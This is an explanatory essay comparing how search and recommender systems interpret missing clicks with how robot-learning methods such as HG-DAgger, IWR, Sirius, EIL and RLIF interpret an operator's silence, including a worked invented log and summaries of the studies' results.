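# What search and recommender systems teach about reading an operator's silence as approval in robot learning

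## Clicks on search results and takeovers of robots

Implicit feedback is evidence about people's judgments that comes from their ordinary behaviour rather than from ratings or questionnaires. Search engines collect it from clicks. For a robot with a human supervisor, it comes from takeovers, when the supervisor takes control of the robot (robotics papers also call these interventions). Most search results get no click, and much of a supervised robot's working time can pass without a takeover, so anyone training a system on these records has to decide what the absence of a click or takeover means.

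Search engineers have worked for more than twenty years on how to interpret a missing click, and they found that it often means the user never looked at the result. Robot learning came later to the similar question of how to interpret an operator's silence. One approach is to treat silence as approval, on the assumption that an operator who did not take over saw what the robot did and judged it good enough. Anyone with a log of supervised robot operation has to decide how far to trust that assumption, and the methods search and recommendation developed for missing clicks are an obvious place to look for help.

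### What a search log records

Thorsten Joachims's 2002 paper *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* describes a search log as a collection of triplets: the query, the ranked list that the engine showed, and the links that the user clicked. In his example, a user types "support vector machine", the name of a machine-learning method, gets ten results and clicks on the first, third and seventh. Clicks are easy to record because the links on the results page lead to an intermediate server, which notes the click and forwards the user to the chosen page.

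Clicks are attractive because they cost little to collect. Without them, an engineer who wants to know which documents suit which queries has to pay experts to judge them or ask users, who seldom answer. Clicks arrive with every query, and large search engines were already receiving millions of queries a day. Joachims trained the ranking function of a meta-search engine, which combines the results of other engines, on a couple of hundred examples and reported better results than Google's for the users in his experiment.

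The naive way to use such a log is to count every clicked result as relevant and every other result as irrelevant. Joachims gave two reasons against this. First, users are less likely to click on a link far down the list, however relevant it is, and they practically never scroll to rank 10,000. Second, in data from an earlier search engine, the average rank of clicked links over roughly 1,400 queries was almost the same for three ranking methods, even though people judged the methods to differ substantially in quality. Joachims attributed this to users scanning about the first ten links and clicking on the most promising ones, whether or not any of them are good.

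So he drew a weaker conclusion from each click. If the user read the list from top to bottom, a click on link 3 meant that they had seen link 2 and passed over it, which suggests that link 3 is better. By the same reasoning, a click on link 7 suggests that it is better than links 2, 4, 5 and 6. The rule supports no conclusion about links 8 to 10, because a missing click counts as evidence only when a click further down the list gives some reason to believe that the user looked at the link.

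Fourteen years later, *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) called the naive labels "severely biased" and gave a simple condition for a click: a user clicks on a result if and only if they look at it and find it relevant. Under this condition, a click shows that the user did both, but a missing click doesn't show whether they failed to look at the result or looked and found it irrelevant.

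Recommender systems, which choose films, products or posts to show to a user, have the same gap in their data. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) explain in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* that purchases, views and clicks supply only positive examples, so a learner has to find its negative examples among the items the user did not touch. The user may have left an item untouched because it doesn't match their interests or because they don't know it exists.

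### From copying an operator to correcting a robot

A policy is the learned rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does. Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to get one. A person performs the task, the robot records observations and actions, and the policy is trained to output actions close to the recorded ones, for instance by minimising the squared difference. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it does not account for how a robot's actions determine what it observes next. A slightly misplaced grip produces a camera image that no demonstration contained. With no example to follow, the policy makes another error and drifts further from the demonstrations.

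*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies this compounding of errors. If a policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes, on average, over a task of T steps. For a task of 600 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 360 mistakes, compared with the 0.6 expected without compounding. This is the worst case, but on some tasks the number of mistakes does grow with the square of T.

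Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), begins with a policy trained on the expert's demonstrations. The robot runs that policy, and the expert then gives the right action for every situation the robot reached. The procedure adds these labelled situations to the original data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle. The data therefore come to include situations that the robot's own mistakes lead to. Under suitable conditions, the expected extra cost shrinks from T²ε to about uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate in the situations the learned policies visit and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If an expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

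Later theory has made the case for DAgger less clear-cut. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that behaviour cloning can also achieve linear rather than quadratic growth if training penalises the policy by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. This result assumes that the expert is deterministic, that the policy uses the same parameters at every step and that the class of policies contains the expert's own. Robot arms, however, move in continuous space. For that setting, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructed physically stable systems on which every smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Policies that commit to short sequences of actions can avoid this growth,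 as can diffusion policies, which generate actions by a random process. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. Correction during operation is therefore one of several remedies, but it is well motivated for robot arms.

DAgger requires a lot of work from a human expert. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, calculated that a 30-second manipulation task with 20 control steps a second would require a person to label 600 situations for each run, and to guess the right motor command in each. Labelling while the robot moves is also difficult. A driver whose steering has no effect on the car gets no feedback from it. One version of DAgger randomly sends either the expert's action or the policy's to the motors at each step, with weighted odds. The driver experiences this as something like a lag in the controls and starts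 to overcorrect.

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) raise those objections in *HG-DAgger*, whose "HG" stands for human-gated. In their method, the policy runs until the human sees that it has entered an unsafe region. The human then takes full control, brings the system back to safety, and returns control to the policy. The method adds only the human's actions during these recoveries to the training data. They tested it on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between, where the expert took control by turning the steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. In the trials with a real vehicle and simulated obstacles, behaviour cloning led to one collision and six road departures, DAgger to one collision and one road departure, and HG-DAgger to none. Kelly and colleagues warn that they had too little driving data to give these results statistical weight.

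The scheme has since moved from cars to robot arms and is still in use. Mandlekar and colleagues had remote operators watch a simulated arm on video and take over by holding down a smartphone button. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes a large model that uses camera images and written instructions to fold clothes. Its developers record corrections only while the operator is in control. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) reports similar rounds of data collection for a model that handles objects on a desk.

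### The takeover as a click with the sign reversed

Search logs and robot logs have the same structure. A search engine shows a result that the user may click, and a robot performs a step that the operator may interrupt by taking over. A step without a takeover is a silent step, and a short run of them is a silent window. Both correspond to a search result without a click. This correspondence is an inference from the two literatures, not an experimental finding of either.

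A click, however, marks something good, while a takeover marks something bad. A naive search learner therefore treats silence as rejection and underrates good results that nobody saw, whereas a naive robot learner treats silence as approval and overrates bad steps that nobody saw. Both mistakes still favour whatever the system already does. A relevant document at the bottom of the list gets no clicks and stays there. A clumsy movement that the operator misses goes into the training data as an example to imitate.

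Both readings assume that somebody looked. HG-DAgger builds this assumption into its definitions. The human is in control exactly when the situation lies outside the set that the human considers safe, so every silent step counts as safe. Kelly and colleagues note that their method does not suit domains in which the expert cannot quickly spot danger and react. Since HG-DAgger discards the silent steps, the only harm from an unnoticed error is a missed correction. The assumption matters more when a method trains on silence. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) does this by counting the robot's behaviour as good enough while the expert does not intervene.

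There is some direct evidence that robot operators look away. *Attune* (2026) presents a tool that shows people where they looked while watching robot video in six views. Several participants recognised that they had an unconscious habit of disengaging when the scene became predictable. The study is small and concerns gaze rather than missed errors, but this habit would mean that operators watch the predictable parts of a robot's work least.

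A takeover differs from a click in two ways. It gives more information, because it also shows what the robot should have done instead. But it is a less precise guide to when the fault occurred, because a person reacts only after something has visibly started to go wrong. The hand-control system in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) compensates by storing the last five seconds of robot states. The operator picks a point in that period and the robot returns to it, so the correction starts before the error has grown. In a log without such a rewind, the last silent seconds before a takeover should probably be treated as part of the takeover rather than as approval.

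### An invented log

In an invented example, a robot arm carries parts across a workbench and inserts them into a housing while a remote operator supervises. An engineer cuts the record into 1,000 ten-second windows, each long enough to contain both an error and the reaction to it. Routine transport appears in 800 windows and delicate insertion in the other 200. The robot does something bad in 40 of the transport windows and 60 of the insertion windows.

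The operator watches 30% of the transport windows and 90% of the insertion windows. Within each phase, whether the operator watches is independent of whether the robot is doing well. The operator takes over in every bad window they watch and never in a good one.

| Phase | Windows | Bad | Watched | Takeovers | Silent | Silent and bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine transport | 800 | 40 | 240 | 12 | 788 | 28 |
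| Delicate insertion | 200 | 60 | 180 | 54 | 146 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 420 | 66 | 934 | 34 |

The engineer can read only the columns for windows, takeovers and silent windows from the log. Twelve takeovers in 800 transport windows would fit equally well with a robot that errs twelve times under an operator who never looks away.

Reading silence as approval labels 934 windows as good, and 900 of those labels (about 96%) are correct. The 34 windows it mislabels are a third of all the bad windows, and 28 of them are in transport. Nobody was watching during 580 of the 934 silent windows, so most of the supposed approvals don't reflect an operator's judgment.

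Keeping only the takeovers, as HG-DAgger does, avoids the false approvals but still distorts where the robot appears to fail. Takeovers occur in 1.5% of transport windows and 27% of insertion windows, an eighteenfold difference, while the true error rates of 5% and 30% differ by a factor of six. The two ratios differ because the detection rate, the probability that a bad step leads to a takeover, is higher in insertion. In general, this rate depends on whether the operator looks, recognises the error and acts on it. In this log it depends only on whether the operator looks, so it is 30% in transport and 90% in insertion.

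Silent windows are bad at nearly the same rate in both phases, about 3.6% in transport and 4.1% in insertion. The transport rate is low because the robot seldom errs in that phase. The robot errs often during insertion, and the rate is low there only because the operator was watching and took over for most of the errors, so those windows weren't silent.

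## Reasons for not clicking and for not intervening

The operator in the invented log misses errors only because they aren't watching. Real people have other reasons for doing nothing. They may look at something without recognising how good or bad it is. They may notice a robot in trouble and wait to see whether it gets out by itself, or decide that acting isn't worth the effort. They may also be satisfied, which is the only case where their silence means approval. A log records all of these the same way, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the log.

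### Where searchers look

Search researchers got some of that evidence by tracking people's eyes. For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues had students at Cornell University answer ten questions using Google. For half the questions, the students had to find a particular web page, and for the other half a fact, such as which actor starred in the original *Time Machine* film. They chose their own queries and followed whatever links they liked. An eye tracker recorded their fixations, which are pauses of about 200 to 300 milliseconds in which people take in most of what they see. The first phase had 34 participants, 29 of whom produced usable eye data.

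Participants viewed the first two results almost equally often. Their attention dropped after the second result and again after about the sixth, because only five or six fitted on the screen without scrolling. Those who scrolled paid fairly even attention to the rest of the page. So when participants didn't click on the eighth result, the most likely reason was often that they hadn't seen it.

At the top of the page, whether people looked at a result explains less about whether they clicked on it. People viewed the first two results about equally but clicked on the first substantially more often, seemingly in part because they trusted Google's ordering. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), a longer account of the same study, reports that under Google's normal ordering, participants clicked on neither of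 the top two results in 45 of 85 cases. People view these two results the most, so in many of those cases they must have looked without clicking.

The eye data also supported Joachims's 2002 rule, which treats a missing click as evidence only when the user clicked a lower result. Before clicking on the third result, participants had viewed the second in 82.6% of cases and the first in 73.9%. They had viewed the fourth in 47.8% of cases and the sixth in 8.7%. Human judges agreed with 80.8% of the rule's inferences that a clicked result was better than the skipped ones above it. Two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time.

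Even a direct measurement of looking has errors. When people clicked on the first result, the tracker recorded a look at it only 90.6% of the time, though few can have clicked on it without seeing it. Radlinski and Joachims (2005), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback*, add that the tracker sometimes recorded no looks at all, which they attribute partly to tracker errors and partly to queries that returned no results.

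In a second phase, the researchers changed the order of the results. They recruited 22 more students and obtained usable eye data from 16. A proxy server intercepted each Google results page and, depending on the participant's group, left it alone, swapped the top two results or reversed the whole list. No participant suspected anything. With the list reversed, people looked further down the page, and the average rank of the results they clicked went from 2.66 to 4.03. They also clicked less, 0.64 times per query compared with 0.80.

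So participants responded to quality when they looked, but they also lowered their standards. Human judges had ranked the results by how promising they appeared, with 1 as the best. Clicked results had an average rank of 2.10 in the normal list and 2.45 in the reversed one. People might click a result on a bad page that they would have passed over on a good one. Each group had only five or six people with usable eye data, so these effect sizes are rough estimates.

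### Satisfied without clicking

*Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) showed that it is often unsafe to assume that a user who clicks on nothing found nothing useful. The paper defines good abandonment as a search in which the results page itself meets the user's need, leaving no reason to click or to try another query. For example, someone who searches for "1 USD in GBP" can read the exchange rate on the page and leave.

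To estimate how common this is, they sampled abandoned queries from one week of Google's 2008 logs, counting a query as abandoned if no click or further query followed within 24 hours. The sample covered phones and PCs in three countries. They judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each query without a click.

| Country | Abandoned mobile queries that a results page could answer | Abandoned PC queries that a results page could answer |
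|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These are upper limits, because they describe an ideal page. Li and colleagues judged that the pages Google actually returned clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of the answerable mobile cases and 56% of the answerable PC cases. They had to rely on their own judgment throughout, since a log doesn't record what a user wanted or whether the user got it. In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, Williams, Kiselava and colleagues (2016) point out that the problem is worse on phones, where search providers try to satisfy people directly on the results page.

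A satisfied searcher's silence is less specific than a satisfied operator's. It applies to the whole page and doesn't show which result helped, while the operator's applies to what the robot was doing.

### The effort of acting

Li and colleagues offered another explanation for the difference between phones and PCs. Opening a web page on a phone in 2008 was slow and clumsy, so people may have avoided it by asking questions that the results page could answer. If so, the effort of opening a page affected how often people clicked, whatever they thought of the results.

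Taking over a robot takes more effort than clicking. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, studied corrections that people made by pushing a robot arm. Each of 60 participants supervised 64 attempts to place coloured shapes in matching holes. Half the participants supervised a competent robot, which would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts without help, and half supervised an incompetent one, which would have succeeded in 25%. People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot and were more prone to give unnecessary ones to the competent robot. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the competent robot too much and therefore miss corrections it needed.

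The participants had a reason to make the effort, because the experimenters had promised extra pay for successful placements. But the incompetent robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts, compared with 16 for the competent one. Tiredness or resignation could explain this result, though the experiment doesn't establish either. The reversed search pages showed a similar pattern, with people settling for less when the surrounding search results were worse. No study has tested whether the two effects have the same cause, but if operators do lower their standards when a robot fails often, their silence will be the weakest evidence of approval early in training, when the robot fails most.

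Wang and colleagues also note that current methods for learning from people's labels, including approval inferred from silence, need almost perfectly accurate labels.

### Waiting for the robot to recover

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked operators why they had waited. The study took place at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, with 27 staff and doctoral students from CSIRO and Monash University. The researchers classed 11 as novices, 11 as intermediate and 5 as experienced. Each participant supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnel systems, and could help it once in each system by placing a waypoint for it to drive to.

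The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened. In the first, second and fourth scenarios, the robot eventually got stuck in a narrow tunnel, at a dead end or near an obstacle. In the third, it failed to enter an unexplored tunnel. The researchers measured each intervention against a reference time, when the robot had been stuck at the planned failure point for ten seconds.

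Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced participants, and their timing varied less. They tended to react to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stalled or come up against a wall. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds after the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. After intervening, one experienced participant thought the robot would probably have corrected itself if they had been more patient.

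One person therefore intervened and another stayed silent in response to the same robot behaviour. The patient operator had seen the problem and expected the robot to solve it. A learner that treats this silence as approval will label the steps in which the robot was stuck as good. A ten-second window like those in the invented log could also end before such an operator acts.

Waiting to intervene seems to have been reasonable here. When the researchers continued the simulation from each intervention, the robot covered significantly more ground after help from intermediate and experienced participants than after help from novices. Novices' help was no better on average than leaving the robot alone. These results reflect both when people intervened and where they sent the robot, so they don't isolate the value of waiting.

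The evidence on timing is also limited. Only five participants were experienced, and anyone who can intervene only once has a reason to hold back that an ordinary operator lacks. The statistical test also appears to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person contributed four, so the differences between groups are probably less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

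### Looking without recognising

The tunnel study also gives some evidence that people miss errors they can see. In the third scenario, the robot reached a junction late in its run and chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants recognised this as a mistake and corrected it. Some of the others may not have had the chance, because the run ended as soon as a participant placed a waypoint. In the first scenario, novice and intermediate participants directed the robot into a narrow tunnel because they did not recognise how difficult it would be. The participants who missed these problems would have been classed as attentive by gaze tracking.

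Searchers make similar mistakes because they judge a page from its title and a short extract. Radlinski and Joachims simulated users who saw a noisy estimate of each document's relevance, then inferred preferences from what those users clicked on and skipped. At the four noise levels, 5%, 11%, 18% and 48% of the preferences favored the less relevant document. The rankings learned from these preferences improved at every level, but by less as the noise grew.

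Most of the reasons for silence therefore have some counterpart in search, although the match is an inference from separate studies.

| Reason for silence | Counterpart in search | Quality of the silent robot step |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking | Results that the user never views | Unknown |
| Looking but not recognising | Good pages with unpromising extracts | Possibly bad in a way that is hard to see |
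| Waiting for recovery | None that is close, since a result doesn't improve while the user waits | Bad, at least for the moment |
| Not worth the effort | Avoiding slow or awkward page loads | Bad, but tolerable to this operator |
| Satisfied | Good abandonment, for the page as a whole | Good enough |

Waiting is the hardest of these reasons to handle with methods borrowed from search. The main problem in search is finding out whether the user looked, but an operator who is waiting is probably looking closely.

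### Trainers who mean different things by silence

Some people use silence to communicate, but they mean different things by it. In *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014), Loftin, Peng and colleagues had people train a virtual dog to chase away approaching rats. After each move, the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers then classified each session by whether the trainer usually rewarded correct moves and whether they usually punished incorrect ones.

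In 125 of the 227 sessions in the first two experiments, trainers mainly gave rewards and let most mistakes pass without comment. In another 93 they usually responded to both correct moves and mistakes, and in 3 to neither. Reading silence as approval assumes that trainers punish mistakes and let correct moves pass, but only 6 sessions fitted that pattern. The researchers recruited some of these trainers from dog-training groups, where many people prefer rewards to punishment, but the pattern was also rare in a third experiment with online workers, appearing in only 4 of 519 sessions. In the first experiment, trainers ended about 15% of sessions with a different strategy from the one they began with.

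Loftin and colleagues described these habits with three probabilities. The trainer misjudges a move with probability ε. They stay silent after a move that they think correct with probability μ₊, and after one that they think incorrect with probability μ₋. The chance of silence is then:

- after a correct move, (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋
- after an incorrect move, εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose a trainer rewards nearly everything they like and seldom punishes, so that μ₊ is 0.1 and μ₋ is 0.9. At an error rate of about 0.085, the average in the first two experiments, silence follows 17% of correct moves and 83% of incorrect ones, so it is about five times as likely after a mistake. A learner that took this trainer's silence as approval would misread most of it. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, a companion paper, reports that accurately interpreting a lack of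 feedback can significantly speed up learning.

A robot operator whose only signal is a takeover cannot give a reward, so every step the operator likes passes in silence. In Loftin's terms, μ₊ is 1. The dog trainers' habits show that the meaning of silence depends on what else the person could have done, so they don't establish that reading silence as approval is wrong when a takeover is the only signal. Adding a "good" button to the robot's interface would change what silence means.

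Instructions can matter as well. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues had 26 people judge the moves in recorded games of Pac-Man by pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. On average, they pressed neither key for 30% of the moves. At first the instructions didn't mention silence. Then the researchers told half the participants that the learner would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups judged the same games again, mirrored so that they looked new.

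The researchers measured the value of each set of judgments by giving it to a learning program and averaging the program's score over 1,000 games. With the original instructions, the program averaged 462 points on one board and 413 on the other. When the instructions made silence mean "no mistake", the averages fell to 447 and 371. When the instructions made silence mean "could have done better", the averages were 459 and 410, nearly the same as with the original instructions.

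Cederborg and colleagues also varied how the program interpreted silence. Taking it as "good" worked better than taking it as "bad", even when the instructions had given it the opposite meaning. A control experiment that ignored the human judgments weakens this as evidence for reading silence as approval. In that experiment, labelling every move in the videos as good also gave better results than labelling every move as bad. The recorded player was much better than random, so a positive label was a sensible default whether or not anyone had judged the move. The researchers accept that this explains part of their result.

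### What silence is worth on the invented log

The same confusion can arise with the invented log, where a window is probably good even before we know whether the operator stayed silent. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence from silence itself. It is the probability of silence in a good window divided by the probability of silence in a bad one. Multiplying the prior odds that a window is good by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio of 1 means that silence carries no information.

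The operator in the example never takes over in a good window, so the probability of silence there is 1. In a bad window, it is one minus the detection rate. Silence is therefore 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as likely in a good window as in a bad one during transport, and 1/0.1, or 10, times as likely during insertion. In transport, the odds that a window is good are 760 to 40, or 19 to 1, and silence raises them to about 27 to 1. In insertion, the odds are 140 to 60, or about 2.3 to 1, and silence raises them to about 23 to 1.

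| Phase | Good windows overall | Detection rate | Likelihood ratio of silence | Good windows among the silent ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine transport | 95% | 30% | about 1.4 | 96.4% |
| Delicate insertion | 70% | 90% | 10 | 95.9% |

If the operator had left the room during transport, 95% of the silent transport windows would still be good. A check of 100 of them would find 5 bad windows on average, compared with about 4 when the operator watches 30% of the time, and chance could easily hide that difference. So a high proportion of good behaviour among silent steps is poor evidence that anyone approved of them.

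Combining the phases hides how much silence differs in value as evidence between them. Over the whole log, 34 of the 100 bad windows are silent, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.9. This ratio is too high for transport and much too low for insertion.

Repeated silence can make up for weak attention if the operator's lapses are independent. Six or seven silent passes over the same transport movement would provide about as much evidence as one silent insertion window. If the operator always looks away at the same point in the task, the extra passes add no evidence.

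The other reasons for silence weaken it as evidence of approval in the same way as inattention. Suppose the operator still watches 90% of the insertion windows but does not intervene on a third of the errors they see, either to give the robot time or to save effort. The detection rate falls from 90% to 60%, and the likelihood ratio from 10 to 2.5. The silent windows now include 24 bad ones instead of 6, and the share of good ones falls to about 85%. An eye tracker would not detect this change, because the operator is watching as much as before.

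Unnecessary takeovers also make silence weaker evidence of a good window, because they make silence less common in good windows. If the operator takes over in a fraction f of the good windows and a fraction d of the bad ones, the likelihood ratio for silence is (1 − f)/(1 − d). If a nervous operator interrupted 30% of both the good and the bad transport windows, the ratio would be 1, and silence would carry no information about the robot.

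## What robot methods now do with uninterrupted stretches

An engineer training a robot has to decide how to use each silent step, usually without knowing why the operator stayed silent. The simplest choice is to leave silent steps out, as HG-DAgger does, but this would discard all 900 good windows in the invented log. Other methods copy silent steps with less weight, use them to limit a score, or assign them a reward of zero. Some recent systems ignore silence and judge the robot's steps by whether the task succeeded.

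### The cost of discarding silence

A policy trained only on takeovers may learn to get out of trouble without learning to avoid it. Spencer and colleagues give a constructed example in which a robot can go left or right at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches a bad state, where the expert takes over and demonstrates the way out. HG-DAgger keeps only that demonstration. A policy that always goes left and then copies the recovery perfectly has no training error, yet it causes a takeover on every run.

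This argument supports learning from the robot's steps just before a takeover, which show that going left was a mistake, but it doesn't show that the other silent steps are worth keeping. Mandlekar and colleagues give a reason to keep those too. If each round of training uses only takeovers, the policy's behaviour can change so much that it makes new mistakes in situations the corrections don't cover. Silent steps record what the current policy does, so copying them keeps the next policy close to it.

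### Copying silent steps with less weight

Mandlekar and colleagues' method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), stores takeover steps and silent steps separately, draws half of every training batch from each, and trains the policy to copy both. In a log with nine silent steps for every takeover step, each takeover step therefore counts nine times as much as a silent one. IWR gives takeovers this extra weight because, in manipulation tasks, people tend to take over where only a precise sequence of movements will work, such as when the robot inserts a pod into a coffee machine.

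The researchers tested IWR on a simulated robot arm. One operator supervised the arm as it threaded a rod through a ring, and three supervised it as it loaded a coffee machine. Each operator started with 30 demonstrations and then completed three rounds of supervised operation. A round ended when the number of steps the operator had contributed during takeovers reached about a third of the number of steps in the demonstrations.

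The initial policies succeeded in 58.0% of threading attempts and 52.0% of coffee attempts. After the last round, IWR reached 87.3% and 87.5%, compared with 75.3% and 69.6% for HG-DAgger. Using the same amount of human control for full demonstrations gave 76.7% and 64.9%.

Each method had collected its own data, so IWR might have benefited from better data as well as better training. To check this, the researchers trained every method on each of the final threading datasets.

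| Method used to collect the data | Success with takeovers only | Success with all steps weighted equally | Success with IWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 80.0% | 87.3% |
| All steps weighted equally | 72.0% | 74.7% | 84.7% |
| IWR | 81.3% | 86.0% | 87.3% |

On the same data, keeping silent steps at equal weight raised success by 3 to 5 percentage points over discarding them. Rebalancing added another 7 and 10 points on two datasets but only about 1 point on the third. The smaller differences could be chance, since each figure averages three training runs on one operator's data and some standard deviations exceed 5 points. Keeping silent steps also beat discarding them in the coffee task, where IWR reached 85.6% on HG-DAgger's data, compared with 69.6% for HG-DAgger itself.

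Mandlekar and colleagues keep silent steps to stabilise training and don't claim that the operator approved of them. The policy still learns to copy every silent action, including errors that the operator missed and the robot's last actions before each takeover, when things were already going wrong.

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) treats the robot's last actions before a takeover separately. Its system, Sirius, sorts the data into four classes: full demonstrations, takeovers, robot steps just before a takeover, and all other robot steps. Sirius sets a target share of training for each class and weights every step in the class by that target divided by the class's actual share of the data.

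Takeovers get a target share of one half, and the steps just before them get zero. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and the other robot steps receive whatever remains. As an illustration with invented proportions:

| Class | Share of the data | Target share | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Steps just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
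| Other robot steps | 75% | 40% | about 0.53 |

Liu and colleagues excluded the 15 robot actions before each takeover because their operator took about two seconds to react, enough time for roughly 15 actions.

Sirius was tested on two simulated assembly tasks and on a real arm that fitted gears onto shafts and packed coffee pods. The reported improvements in success over the best earlier methods were 8% in simulation and 27% on the real arm. The main comparison was with IWR, which also trains on uninterrupted stretches, so these figures measure the benefit of finer weighting, not of keeping those stretches. The real-robot results come from one training run per method, with 32 trials of the chosen policy, and each task had only one operator.

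Another test comes closer to comparing Sirius with a method that discards silent data. Liu and colleagues varied takeovers' share of the training from its natural level to a maximum where the other robot steps had no weight. Success was highest when takeovers made up half of the training and fell at larger or smaller shares, so some silent data helped. Success also fell when the researchers treated the steps just before takeovers like any other robot steps.

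The amount of silent data mattered less. The researchers limited storage to 500 runs, although the two simulated tasks had produced more than 3,000 and 1,600. Deleting the runs with the fewest takeovers worked at least as well as keeping everything, and training converged twice as fast. The remaining runs still contained silent steps, but most of the uneventful runs were evidently redundant.

Sirius had some protection against missed errors because the operator made sure every run succeeded. An unnoticed error could have made a run slow or clumsy, but could not have made it fail. An engineer whose log includes failed runs would need to remove them to get the same protection.

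### Using silence to limit a score

Spencer and colleagues' Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) assumes less about silence than methods that imitate the robot's uninterrupted actions. It learns a score Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and the robot chooses the action with the lowest score. When a human takes over, EIL labels the early part of the preceding stretch of robot control good enough and a fixed final fraction bad. It treats the human's actions as examples to follow.

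EIL turns these labels into conditions on the score, using a threshold B:

- for a good-enough action, Q(s, a) ≤ B
- for a bad action, Q(s, a) > B
- for a human action a and every alternative a′, Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′)

It enforces the conditions with hinge losses, penalties that fall to zero once a condition holds and grow in proportion to the size of any violation:

- for a good-enough action, max(0, Q(s, a) − B)
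- for a bad action, max(0, B − Q(s, a))
- for a human action, the sum of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) over all alternatives a′

The total loss is the sum of the penalties for good-enough and bad actions, plus λ times the penalty for human actions, where λ sets the weight given to imitation. Spencer and colleagues used B = 0 and λ = 1. With those values, an action taken while the operator is silent adds a penalty of 0.4 if it scores 0.4, and nothing if it scores −0.2.

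Once an action the operator didn't interrupt scores below the threshold, EIL stops pushing its score down, so the policy can still prefer a different action. This suits an operator who tolerates behaviour they wouldn't have chosen. But if the operator missed an error, EIL still pushes that action's score into the acceptable range.

The researchers tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short movements. The car planned 15 steps ahead, so they labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover bad. When a human supervised a real car around a right turn, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions after 560 steps, 223 of them under human control, while EIL needed 1,120 steps, 311 of them under human control.

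EIL's advantage was smoother driving. On a measure of abrupt steering, where lower is better, its final policy scored 0.0135, compared with 0.0217 for HG-DAgger and 0.0114 for the human. HG-DAgger, whose car weaved, had learned mostly from sharp recovery manoeuvres, while EIL had also learned from ordinary driving.

EIL needed less data than HG-DAgger in simulation, but a fixed scoring rule decided exactly when to take over in those tests. In a separate racing game experiment, the supervisor was a neural network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking scenes, so good and bad actions were mislabelled in both directions. Both methods plateaued at limited performance, so discarding silence did not protect against badly timed takeovers.

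### Giving silence a reward of zero

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, so the policy learns to avoid takeovers.

Reinforcement learning also assigns part of the blame to earlier steps. It multiplies a future reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. If γ is 0.99, a reward of −1 that arrives 15 steps later counts as about −0.86 now. RLIF therefore doesn't need the fixed boundary between good and bad silent steps that EIL and Sirius need.

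Luo and colleagues designed RLIF mainly to learn from operators who can recognise a mistake but aren't good at correcting it. They tested it on three simulated tasks, with strong, medium and weak artificial experts. The scores below are averages over the three expert levels, where 100 is the performance of a reference expert. For HG-DAgger, they tried two rules for when the expert takes over, and the table gives the better average.

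| Task | RLIF | HG-DAgger | RLIF with randomly timed takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen in a robot hand | 78 | 54 | 35 |
| Two-legged walking | 104 | 67 | 67 |
| Hopping | 109 | 51 | 91 |

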